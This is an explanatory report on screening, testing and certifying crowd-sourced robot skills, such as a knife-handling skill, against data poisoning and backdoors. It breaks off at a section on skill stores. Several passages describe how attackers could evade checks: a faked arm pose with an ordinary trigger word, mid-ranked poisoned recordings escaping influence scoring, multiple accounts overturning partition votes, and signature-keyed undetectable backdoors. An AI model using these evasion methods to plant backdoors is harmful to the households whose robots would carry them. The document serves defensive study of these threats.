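A demonstration includes video, recorded commands and an instruction that all describe the same event, so a program can check whether they agree. The arm in the video should move when it is commanded to. If the instruction is to put a knife in a drawer, a knife should be in view, and a model trained on images and text can check whether the video shows it going into the drawer.

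The copied Lego episodes would fail this check, because the commands send the arm to a new position while the pictures show it standing still. A program that lists unusual words could also find the trigger, which appears in three of the 323 instructions.

An attacker who expects an agreement check can easily get around it by moving a real arm to the chosen position while recording and using an ordinary word, such as "gently", as the trigger. The attack by Kalra and colleagues on a simulated racing car would probably pass too, since all the driving in it was correct. Agreement checks are therefore better at catching crude fakes and honest mistakes, such as a camera that has fallen out of sync with the arm, than at catching careful attackers.

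### Watching a sample

People can notice things that nobody wrote a program to look for, but they can't watch everything. Suppose 3 of 323 episodes are bad, as in the Lego experiment, and a reviewer watches 30 chosen at random. She misses all three only if they are among the 293 she doesn't watch, so her chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-\frac{293}{323}\times\frac{292}{322}\times\frac{291}{321}\approx 0.25$$

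To raise the chance to 95%, she would have to watch 204 episodes. Watching all 323 at 15 seconds each would take about 81 minutes, so with a collection this small she should watch them all.

A company with 10 million episodes can't watch them all, because that would take one person more than 20 working years. How much checking a random sample helps depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of episodes, which is unsettled. If an attack needs 1% of the data, a sample of 300 episodes has a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. If three episodes are enough, a sample of 10,000 has a 0.3% chance.

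The reviewer can improve on purely random selection by watching at least one recording from every contributor, and more from new contributors, from jobs that involve blades, and from recordings that a program has flagged. If a new contributor sent in only the three bad episodes, she would be certain to see one of them by watching one recording from each contributor.

She also has to recognise a problem when she sees it. Anyone would notice a picture that stays frozen for 15 seconds, but a red mug on a kitchen table looks ordinary even if it is a trigger.

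### Scoring the teachers

Programs can score any number of recordings. Early work scored the teachers. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) noted that a company may know who made each recording but not how skilled each person is. Their program learns a policy and estimates the teachers' expertise at the same time. It allows each teacher's expertise to vary with the situation, since one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

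When the robot has a fixed list of possible movements, the program assumes that teacher *i* chooses movement *a* in situation *s* with probability

$$\rho_i(s)\,\pi^{*}(a|s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{n}$$

where *π*\* is the best policy, *n* is the number of possible movements and *ρ<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) is the teacher's expertise, between 0 and 1. Suppose there are four movements and the best policy always goes left. A teacher with an expertise of 0.6 goes left 70% of the time and makes each of the other movements 10% of the time. The program searches for the policy and the expertise levels that best explain all the recordings together, and learns less from teachers who look erratic.

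This method beat competing ones in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, on tasks that included simulated robot arms and chess endgames. But the formula treats a poor teacher as someone who moves at random. That description doesn't fit a saboteur who makes the same wrong movement every time, or a left-handed teacher who consistently reaches from the other side.

### Scoring the recordings

Later tools score individual demonstrations. They respond to a real problem, because more data can make a policy worse. DROID, a collection of 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions, hurt the performance of OpenVLA, so the model's developers gave DROID much less weight in training. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, cite this case as a reason to measure quality. Their method, DemInf, scores data by the mutual information between situations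 and movements:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A|S)$$

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. *H*(*A*) is large if the recordings contain many different movements, and *H*(*A*|*S*) is small if the situation largely determines the next movement. Data therefore scores well if it is varied overall but predictable at each moment. If the knife owner reaches from the left and the right equally often in the same situation, *H*(*A*|*S*) rises and the score falls.

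DemInf first compresses the camera images and movements into short lists of numbers. It then estimates how much each recorded moment adds to the mutual information by comparing it with the moments most similar to it, and averages these estimates over each demonstration. The company discards the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

Hejna and colleagues report gains of 5–10% on RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks with recordings from several people. For two real tasks, they also had operators deliberately make half the recordings badly, by dropping objects, moving jerkily or taking long detours. In the dish-rack task, DemInf separated the good recordings from the bad as well as human labels did. In the other task, putting a pen in a cup, a policy trained on all the recordings did slightly better than one trained on DemInf's selection, probably because even clumsy recordings taught it something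 about the scene.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead score a demonstration by its effect on whether the robot succeeds. The direct way to measure that would be to train the policy again without each demonstration in turn, which would take far too long. CUPID uses influence functions, a mathematical shortcut that estimates how the trained policy would change if one demonstration counted slightly more. The robot first attempts the task *m* times, and each demonstration *d* then gets the score

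$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}R_r\,I(d,r)$$

*R<sub>r</sub>* is 1 if attempt *r* succeeded and −1 if it failed. *I*(*d*, *r*) estimates how strongly demonstration *d* pushed the policy towards the movements it made in attempt *r*. A demonstration's score is positive if it mostly contributed to successful attempts and negative if it mostly contributed to failures.

Twenty-five attempts per task on a real arm were enough for CUPID to find useful patterns. In one task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the recordings, the direction also tended to go with the background colour, and the policy had partly learned to follow the colour. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). After CUPID removed the recordings responsible, a new policy succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%).

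Filtering doesn't always help. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while in another about 15% of the recordings were enough. Scoring a whole collection also takes about as much computing as training the policy, which is a serious burden for a large shared model. Agia and colleagues suggest using small policies to choose the data for big ones, and recordings chosen this way improved the further training of the model π0.

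### Poor recordings and poisoned ones

The bookshelf policy had something very like an accidental backdoor, with a white background as the trigger. CUPID could trace it because the background was white in every test. An attacker's trigger would be missing from ordinary tests, so the attacker's recordings would have little influence on the robot's behavior in those tests. Their scores would probably be close to zero, in the middle of the ranking, where a company has no reason to remove them.

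CUPID may be more useful after an accident. If a robot dropped a knife, the maker could rank the recordings by how strongly they pushed the policy towards opening the gripper at that moment. The method doesn't need any successful attempts for comparison. It is untested against a real backdoor and may not work there, but it would give the maker a list of recordings to check.

DemInf has different weaknesses. Hejna and colleagues warn that it may favour demonstrations with long pauses, because pauses are very predictable, and that it assumes every demonstration completes the task. In the poisoned Lego episodes, the robot holds one position throughout and never completes the task. This stillness might raise the episodes' scores, while the unusual arm position might lower them, and only an experiment would show which effect is stronger.

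Researchers built these tools to find poor data, and the main experiments with DemInf and CUPID don't test them against anyone trying to hide a poisoned recording. The deliberately clumsy recordings come closest to such a test, but the operators who made them weren't trying to look competent. In 2026, Bühler and Schutera still listed dataset auditing and the detection of unusual movements as future work. A company can reasonably say that such a tool improves its data, but it shouldn't claim that the tool protects customers from sabotage.

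### Averages that ignore extremes

If a reviewer can't find every bad lesson, the company can at least limit what each contributor changes. Suppose five robots in a federated system each report how much to raise one shared weight, and the reports are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50. The mean is 10.8, so using it would let one robot make the change about ten times as large as the others reported. The median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the 50 were 5 million.

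The median works as long as most of the robots are honest. If two of the five report 50, the median rises only to 1.1, but if three do, it jumps to 50. It also doesn't stop normal-sized changes that all shift the result the way the attacker wants.

The greater harm is to honest people with unusual needs. Suppose 990 of 1,000 robots never meet a wheelchair and leave one weight in the model unchanged, while 10 robots in the homes of wheelchair users raise it by 1. If the company combines these changes by taking the mean, the weight rises by 0.01. If it takes the median, the weight doesn't change, and the company's next model learns nothing from those 10 robots.

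### Fifty models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method, with a proof, that can be used on pooled recordings. The method divides the training examples into groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example determines its group, so adding or changing other examples cannot move it. A poisoned example can therefore corrupt only the model for its own group.

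Suppose there are 50 models, and 35 vote to keep the gripper closed while 15 vote to open it. Each corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the other side, which narrows the gap by two. Ten corrupted models make it 25 to 25, and an eleventh changes the result. If *v*<sub>1</sub> is the winner's vote and *v*<sub>2</sub> the runner-up's, the number of corrupted models that the vote can tolerate is

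$$\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor\frac{35-15}{2}\right\rfloor=10$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The answer is 9 if the rule for ties favours opening the gripper. An attacker who replaces an honest example instead of adding one may affect two groups, the one that lost the honest example and the one that gained its replacement.

None of the screening methods described above offers this guarantee, which doesn't depend on recognising the attack. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

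The strength of the guarantee varies greatly with the task. Levine and Feizi protected the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples for handwritten digits, but against only nine for small colour photographs. The guarantee is stronger when models learn well from few examples, because the data can then be split into many groups and the models trained on them tend to agree. Robot policies need a lot of data, so their guarantee is likely to be closer to the one for photographs.

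Researchers have since improved the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) places each example in several groups according to a fixed plan. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the networks to measure the worst case, though only for attacks that change training labels.

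Voting may also protect against poisoning better than anyone can prove. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), the attacker altered 10% of the data used to train a small language model. In one case, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model but 1.49% against a vote of 20 models. An attack designed to beat the vote might do better.

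### From one answer to a whole task

A robot makes a long series of decisions, each affecting the next. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the voting method to this case by assigning whole episodes to groups, training a policy on each group, and having the policies vote at every step. The policies were trained with reinforcement learning, in which recordings include a score for each action, rather than plain imitation.

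COPA can count the policies' votes in three ways. It can use only the current step's votes, add up the votes from a fixed number of recent steps, or add them up over whichever number of recent steps gives the clearest result. Adding up recent votes helped in Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, where the right move is often the same for several steps in a row. Using only the current step's votes often did better in Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, and in a simulated driving task.

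Wu and colleagues also calculated the lowest score that poisoning could cause over a whole game. Their program works out which moves an attacker could force at each step, follows each move to the situations it leads to, and repeats. The calculation covered only the first 400 of Freeway's 2,000 steps and 75 of Breakout's 600 because the number of branches grows so fast, according to Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

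The calculation also assumes that the same action always has the same result, which isn't true when a robot handles a wet knife. And COPA needs a short list of possible moves, since 50 policies that each propose slightly different joint angles have no common option to vote for. Taking the median angle for each joint would avoid that problem, but it could combine one policy's shoulder angle with another's elbow angle and produce a movement that none of them proposed.

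Liu and colleagues' alternative works with continuous movements. It adds random noise during training so that the finished policy depends only slightly on any one episode. The table compares the two methods at noise levels that gave similar scores. The last two columns show how many poisoned episodes an average decision could tolerate.

| Game | Score without protection | Score with COPA, 50 groups | Score with noise | Episodes tolerated, COPA | Episodes tolerated, noise |
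|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 20.1 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | 385.4 | 325.7 | 320.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

Protection lowered the score by 15% to 18%, and more noise lowered it more. In Breakout, the highest noise level cut the score to 268.4. For Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous movements, noise lowered the score from about 96 to between 83 and 91.

Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker could poison up to 7.17% of the episodes in Freeway without reducing the expected score by more than half. The figure for COPA was 0.008%, though it applies to particular shortened games. Guaranteeing half of the usual score would not make a robot safe in a kitchen, because one that puts away 99 knives safely and drops the hundredth on someone's foot could still have an excellent score.

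Splitting the data may reduce performance more on real robots than in video games. Dividing the 320 clean Lego episodes among 50 policies would give each policy six or seven. Even a policy trained on all 320 succeeded only half the time. A single poisoned episode would also be a much larger share of its group's data. The knife owner's 50 recordings would give each policy only one. The method makes more sense for a company with millions of episodes, but its robots would still have to run 50 policies at once or send their camera images to a computer that can.

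### One person with twelve accounts

COPA's proof holds only up to a certain number of poisoned episodes, even if one attacker uploaded them all. COPA assigns each episode to a group separately, so an attacker who uploads 50 episodes would reach about 32 of the 50 groups. A company could instead put all of a contributor's episodes in the same group, so that an attacker could corrupt only one group's vote, however many episodes he uploaded.

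He would respond by pretending to be several people. If the company assigns contributors to groups at random, 12 accounts would reach about 11 groups on average, enough to overturn a vote of 35 to 15. Fake accounts can also defeat the median, but the attacker then needs more than half of all participants. Any rule that limits each contributor works only as well as the company can tell contributors apart.

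Making accounts expensive discourages one person from opening many. If each account needs a signature from a different NEO robot, which 1X rents out for $499 a month, 12 accounts would cost almost $6,000 for the first month. That would deter a prankster but not a determined criminal, and an attacker who can break into other people's robots would pay nothing. Requiring signatures from cheap hobby arms would offer little protection. Checking identity documents would be stricter, but it would attach names to videos of people's homes. To avoid this, an outside reviewer could hold the names and give the company only a code for each person.

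It can also be hard to say who counts as one contributor. The people who film their chores for Micro1 may be thousands of honest strangers, but an employee with access to the company's files could alter all their videos. Protecting against that employee means treating Micro1 as a single contributor and putting all its recordings in one group. That group would have only one vote despite holding a huge amount of data, which would waste much of the variety that makes the recordings valuable.

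### Rare lessons from honest teachers

All these limits make it hard for a few people to change what the robot does, whatever their reasons. If one teacher in ten is left-handed and the company spreads the left-handed teachers' recordings evenly, each of the 50 policies learns mostly from right-handed people. The left-handed way of passing a knife could then lose every vote by 50 to 0, and that result would count as very secure under this method.

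Scoring can have the same effect. Agia and colleagues taught a robot to put a recycling bin under a shelf, using two recordings of sliding the bin for every one of picking it up and placing it. They then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. DemInf did not help, because it scored the more varied pick-and-place recordings as poor. CUPID, which took the failures into account, kept more of the pick-and-place recordings, and the new policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

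A teacher with a tremor would also produce varied movements, and someone who works with one hand might take a route that looks inefficient. Their recordings could be the best guide for a robot that helps people like them, but CUPID would show this only if somebody tested the robot in those people's homes. If all 25 attempts take place in a kitchen arranged for a right-handed person who can stand, these teachers' recordings will look useless.

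The company should therefore have someone review low-scoring recordings instead of deleting them automatically. Teachers could choose to say that they are left-handed or teach from a wheelchair, so that the company could compare their recordings with those of similar teachers. An attacker could make the same claim to explain away strange movements, so the reviewer would still have to watch the recordings.

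A company could also train the shared model only on lessons that many independent teachers support, and offer unusual ones as skill packages. A left-handed household would get the lesson it needs, and a malicious package would reach only the homes that installed it. The drawback is that disabled people would have to find and install what everyone else gets automatically. If enough of them choose the same package, the company should collect more recordings from the homes that installed it until the lesson is common enough to enter the shared model.

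## Testing a trained skill, and what a pass proves

A reviewer still has to run the finished policy to learn what it does, however carefully the company screens its recordings. For the knife skill, a sensible reviewer would start with inexpensive tests that can't hurt anyone, and move to real blades and homes only after the skill has passed them.

### Simulated kitchens

A simulator is a program that computes how the arm, the knife and the drawer would move and what the robot's cameras would see. In simulation, the policy can attempt the job thousands of times overnight, and a dropped knife does no damage. The resulting success rate is useful only if it is close to the rate on a real robot.

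To find out whether it does, researchers run several policies in both places. They often report the correlation *r*, which reaches 1 when the simulated rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. They also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly the simulator gets the order of the policies wrong:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert\,w_{ij}$$

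Here *n* is the number of policies and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the real success rate of policy *i*. The factor *w<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. If two policies have real success rates of 60% and 50% and the simulator reverses their order, the MMRV is 0.1.

A simulator that halved every success rate would still get a perfect *r* of 1 and a perfect MMRV of 0. Both numbers help a developer choose the best of several policies, but they are much less useful to a reviewer who needs to know how often one policy drops a knife.

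Hickok (2026) built a digital copy of a cheap hobby arm and its surroundings for *SO-101 Bench*, then ran the same policies in simulation and on the real arm. *DREAM* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) describe systems that reconstruct real scenes in simulation.

| Simulator | Policies compared | Order of the policies | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | 5, on 45 layouts | Correct | 9 to 31 points too high |
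| *DREAM* | 3, on two tasks | Correct | Mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
| *SimFoundry* | 3, on stacking dishes and storing a marker | Correct | 32 to 66 points too low |

Hickok recommends treating success in simulation as an upper limit on real success. That suits his simulator, but the other two underestimated real success, so a reviewer can't assume that the error always goes one way. Small physical details can cause such errors. In Hickok's tests, the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and the robot kept knocking it out of place. A simulated knife drawer that slid too easily could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

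Good agreement may also not carry over to new policies. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that SIMPLER, an influential simulator, originally had a correlation of *r* = 0.924 across six versions of policies for a Google robot. Hickok cites a later study with 1,115 real trials, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one.

A policy can score well without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, audited five sets of simulated tasks. On LIBERO, which many of the backdoor studies used, a tiny model with no component for understanding language scored at or near the best published results. A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't show that a robot can follow instructions.

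A reviewer can partly correct a simulator's results with a few real trials. Suppose the knife skill succeeds in 95% of 10,000 simulated runs. The reviewer repeats 100 of those layouts on a real robot, which succeeds in 80 of them, compared with the 94 the simulator predicted. Subtracting this 14-point error from 95% gives an estimated real success rate of 81%. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) cautions that such a correction holds only for the policies and conditions measured.

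### Video models as simulators

Someone has to build or scan each simulated kitchen. A learned world model avoids most of that work. This is a network trained on video to predict the next camera picture from the current one and the robot's movement. The policy reacts to the predicted picture, the network predicts the next one, and this repeats until the job ends. According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), such a model should preserve the ranking of policies, their success and their risk profile if it is to stand in for reality.

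World models do best at ranking policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Google's video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see. The team tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted that the best version would suffer more from an unfamiliar object than from a new background, and least from a soft toy left on the table. Each run lasted only eight seconds, less than half the length of one of the knife owner's demonstrations, and objects occasionally appeared from nowhere.

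Other world models have the opposite fault and show success where the real robot failed. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the instructions specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed it lifting the carton perfectly. This is probably because the model was trained mostly on successful attempts.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using movements they had already carried out and knew to fail. On one group of simulated tasks, a published model rated 79% of 484 failures as successes. On another group, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes but also rated nearly all real successes as failures, so it couldn't tell the two apart there either. Further training on verified failures reduced the 79% to 30% but increased false alarms. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes another attempted fix, which cut the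 average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

World models also tend to miss the point at which a small change makes a policy fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed scenes slightly, for example by moving an object, until a policy that had been succeeding began to fail. In one set of tasks, 95.2% of the responses from seven world models understated the change in success rate. A reviewer who uses such a model to test what happens when the knife drawer is 5 cm lower may see the knife land safely because most training videos end that way.

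### Trials on real robots

Real trials avoid these errors, but each one needs a robot and often a person to arrange the scene, reset it, watch for danger and judge the result, as *X2Real* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore run few. Hickok gave each policy 45 real trials. The best system succeeded in 29 and the next best in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% range for the best system's success rate is about 50% to 77%.

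*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) divided the testing among seven universities. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded the one they preferred. The researchers used 612 such comparisons to rank seven policies. They also tested every policy on every task, which took 4,284 trials. The ranking from the comparisons matched those results more closely than a conventional test with fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

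A third-party reviewer could borrow much of this. Blind comparisons in many laboratories make it hard for one laboratory to favour a client, although Atreya and colleagues did not study evaluators who lie. They also had a trained evaluator try each new policy, ready to intervene, before it went to the others. That step would be essential for a policy that handles blades. Policy developers ran their policies on their own servers, which keeps the weights private, but a reviewer who issues an approval would need proof that households will receive the version the laboratories tested.

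Rankings are also becoming easier to obtain. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started a world model from the opening images of RoboArena trials and used a language model to score the resulting videos. For eight policies, the scores matched the real ranking almost perfectly (*r* = 0.989), and the evaluation took only 100 hours of computing on a high-end processor. But the best of the eight may still be too dangerous to handle knives, and its failure rate is harder to determine than its rank.

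### Searching for failures

Trials under ordinary conditions rarely include the situations that worry people most. In red teaming, testers look for conditions that make a system misbehave. An early version for robots, predictive red teaming, edits a photograph of the scene and estimates from that one picture how much the policy's performance will drop.

The Gemini Robotics Team went further and ran the policy in the edited scene. The team generated scenarios containing a hazard, and a language model kept those in which the robot would need both the picture and the request to act safely. An image editor then added the hazards to pictures of a tabletop, and the video model predicted what the policy would do. In the generated videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team reproduced both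 behaviours on a real robot with props.

These discoveries are valuable because nobody had to put a real hand near the gripper to make them. However, the team reports examples rather than what share of the dangers the search found, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

The ASIMOV benchmarks test a model's judgement by asking it questions about situations, without moving a robot. According to the Gemini Robotics Team, the original uses real scenes and hospital injury reports, and ASIMOV-2.0 adds videos and questions about physical limits. A model could correctly answer that a robot shouldn't carry a knife past a child, but the policy that controls the robot's arm could still make it do so.

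### Other robots and other homes

A skill that passes on one robot may fail on another. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) gives real scores for two robots with different grippers. The first scored higher at recognising the size of objects, by 0.75 to 0.42, but the second scored higher at grasping a named object, by 0.83 to 0.58. The robots may also have run different policies, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the body. But they suggest that a reviewer can't predict one robot's score from another's.

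In Hickok's simulator, the six strongest trained policies also scored 30 to 43 points lower on entirely new kinds of object than on objects in their training data. More surprisingly, one policy's success rate at the same job fell from 39% to 18% when the background and the colour of the robot were new. A reviewer who tests the knife skill only in a white kitchen with a white robot could miss this drop.

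### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the knife skill completes *n* real trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make the run only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the skill fails in less than 1% of attempts under conditions like those tested.

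If 10,000 robots each put knives away once a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day. To support a claim that the skill fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, the reviewer would need 300,000 trials without a failure. At a minute each, those trials would take one robot almost seven months, running day and night.

The calculation treats the trials as independent, which they aren't if they share a kitchen. If the reviewer runs five trials in each of 60 kitchens, the 300 trials include only 60 sets of drawers, lights and worktops. Three divided by 60 is 5%, so as many as one kitchen in 20 could have a feature that makes the robot fail, even though none of the 60 did.

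Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. A skill with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its maker submits it unchanged ten times, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 40%. The reviewer should therefore count every attempt, including failed ones.

Testing will probably miss rare conditions. If something happens once in 10,000 uses, such as a cat jumping onto the worktop at the wrong moment, it has about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 trials. In a fleet of 10,000 robots that each do the job once a day, it would happen about once a day.

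An attacker's trigger, such as the phrase and object that Li and colleagues used, may have no chance of appearing in a test, because the reviewer doesn't know what to try.

### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

A reviewer who can't guess the trigger may look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. Some scanning programs search for a small change to the input that changes the output sharply. Others compare the network's internal responses to different training examples, because the responses to poisoned examples can form a separate group.

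*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such searches have limits. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key and returns a program that works well. For any application *x*, the key lets the firm compute a nearly identical application *x′* that gets the opposite decision. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the program from an honestly trained one.

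A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Any real reviewer has to work within roughly that limit. A reviewer with unlimited computing power could try every possible key, but this would take impossibly long in practice.

One version of the theorem covers a reviewer who can run the model but not look inside it. It works for any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Roughly, the backdoored program checks whether the details of the input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. The reviewer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored program differs from the original.

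Another version assumes the reviewer can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The dishonest firm uses the right data and training method, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for two simple types of model. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. One of these problems concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers widely believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them, and a fast method for solving the problems would remove the guarantee.

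Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They show that a skilled trainer can hide a backdoor, but not that every real backdoor is hidden. A stranger who uploads three bad recordings doesn't control the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave traces that a scan could find.

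The theorem is also about classifiers, and their paper doesn't extend the stronger version to anything like a vision-language-action model. In the weaker version, a reviewer with access to the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The hidden signal may also be hard to use on a robot, because it consists of small, exact changes to the input that a kitchen camera would probably blur. An attacker could deliver exact changes more easily in a typed instruction. A scan is worth running because it may catch a crude backdoor, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model has none.

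### Retraining instead of inspecting

A reviewer can avoid much of this problem by ignoring the submitted weights and training a new policy on the recordings that passed screening, using code she trusts. She then releases her own version, which doesn't include anything the knife owner's training contractor may have hidden in the submitted weights.

Because the strongest backdoor in the theorem depends only on the random numbers, the reviewer has to choose them herself or be able to check how someone else chose them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. They also discuss mathematical proofs that a contractor ran the training correctly, although producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training. These methods suit a contractor who supplies only computing power. If the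 contractor also designs the training method, the reviewer has much more to check.

Retraining a single skill looks affordable. Hickok trained each policy for 36 hours on four high-end processors, starting from a model that someone else had trained. But a backdoor in that starting model could survive the retraining, and few outside reviewers could afford to retrain a company's whole shared model from scratch. Retraining removes the need to trust whoever did the original training, but the reviewer still has to trust the data, because retraining also reproduces any backdoor that screening missed in the recordings.

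### A test list for the knife skill

The table gives one possible list for the knife skill. The numbers are choices, and a reviewer with more money should run more trials.

| Test | What the reviewer varies | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Drawer height, knife shape, lighting and starting position, over 10,000 runs | No pass mark; the worst cases become real trials |
| Ordinary use | 300 real trials in 60 kitchens, with blunt copies of knives | No drops and no contact with anyone |
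| People nearby | Dummies of a child and an adult, standing, approaching or reaching into the drawer | The arm always stops before the blade gets too close |
| Awkward cases | Wet handles, a heavy cleaver, a jammed drawer, a knife under a towel | The robot finishes or puts the knife down safely |
| Instructions | Spelling mistakes, other languages, odd words, "quickly" | The same speed limits and distances apply |
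| Starting positions | Ordinary positions and those used for maintenance | The same behaviour as in ordinary use |
| Interruptions | "Stop", a lost connection or a power cut while the robot holds a knife | The knife stays in the gripper |

The reviewer would repeat the real trials on every model of arm and gripper that the owner wants the approval to cover. She should write down what counts as a failure before the trials begin, or she may be tempted to excuse a near miss afterwards. She should also count dangerous failures separately from harmless ones, such as putting a bread knife in the wrong slot.

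If the skill passes, the approval could read: "Version 4 of this skill, with version 12 of the shared model, on this arm and gripper, put away knives weighing up to 400 g in 300 trials without dropping one." The reviewer could add the 1% bound and describe the 60 kitchens. The approval wouldn't cover a 700 g cleaver, and if every drawer in the tests was below waist height, it wouldn't cover a high cupboard.

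Passing the tests with dummies would be good evidence that the robot stops for people who look and move like the dummies, but a real toddler crawling under the table might look quite different on camera. The approval also wouldn't establish that the skill has no backdoor, that it will still work when the gripper's rubber pads have worn smooth, or whether a family should keep its knives in a drawer.

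### When an update voids the approval

A skill package with its own weights can stay the same when the maker updates the shared model, provided the package doesn't use that model. But many skills will use it, for instance to recognise a knife or understand the instruction, so an update may change how the robot behaves even though nobody has changed the skill.

An update meant to help one ability can damage another. When Xu, Hu and colleagues trained a model further on recordings of grasping, its success at opening a simulated drawer fell from 28 out of 30 trials to 17, then recovered to 26 with more training. Hickok also tested a system in which a language model plans the job and a trained policy does the grasping. With everything else unchanged, replacing the language model changed the system's success rate in 60 simulated trials from 85% to as little as 55%. If a robot relies on a language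 model that runs on another company's computers, that company could cause a change of this size without the reviewer knowing.

Strictly, any change to the policy voids the approval, because the robot no longer runs the version tested in the 300 trials. With weekly updates, the reviewer would need 15,600 real trials a year for this one skill. Smaller retests wouldn't solve the problem. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) notes that nearly identical versions of a model are hard to tell apart with a limited number of real trials. Even in 300 trials, an update that doubled the failure rate from 0.5% to 1% would raise the expected number of failures only from 1.5 to 3.

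A workable rule would suspend the approval after any change to the weights, cameras, gripper or speed limits that the skill depends on, and let the reviewer restore it in stages. She could first feed the recorded camera images from the original trials to both versions and compare the movements they produce, especially when the robot grips or releases the knife. A short set of real trials might be enough if the movements barely differ, but otherwise she should run the whole list again. This comparison would still miss a new backdoor, because the old images don't contain its trigger. She would also need to know which recordings the maker had added and how it had screened them.

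The maker could instead keep the approved version of the shared model on the robot and use it only for knives. The robot would need more memory and the knife skill would miss later improvements, but the approval would stay valid for longer. That trade-off seems reasonable for a job involving blades.

Households can void an approval too. If a family installs the approved skill and then teaches the robot to hold knives differently, the robot no longer runs the version the reviewer tested. The family may be entitled to make that change at home, but the robot should tell them before it saves the new lesson that the approval won't cover it.

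## How robot skill stores and software-agent registries review submissions

An approval protects a household only if the store that supplies its robot's skills requires one. Several companies now run stores for robot skills, but most have published little about how they decide what to accept. There is better evidence for software agents, because security researchers have counted the malicious entries in a large registry of agent skills.

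### What the robot stores ask for

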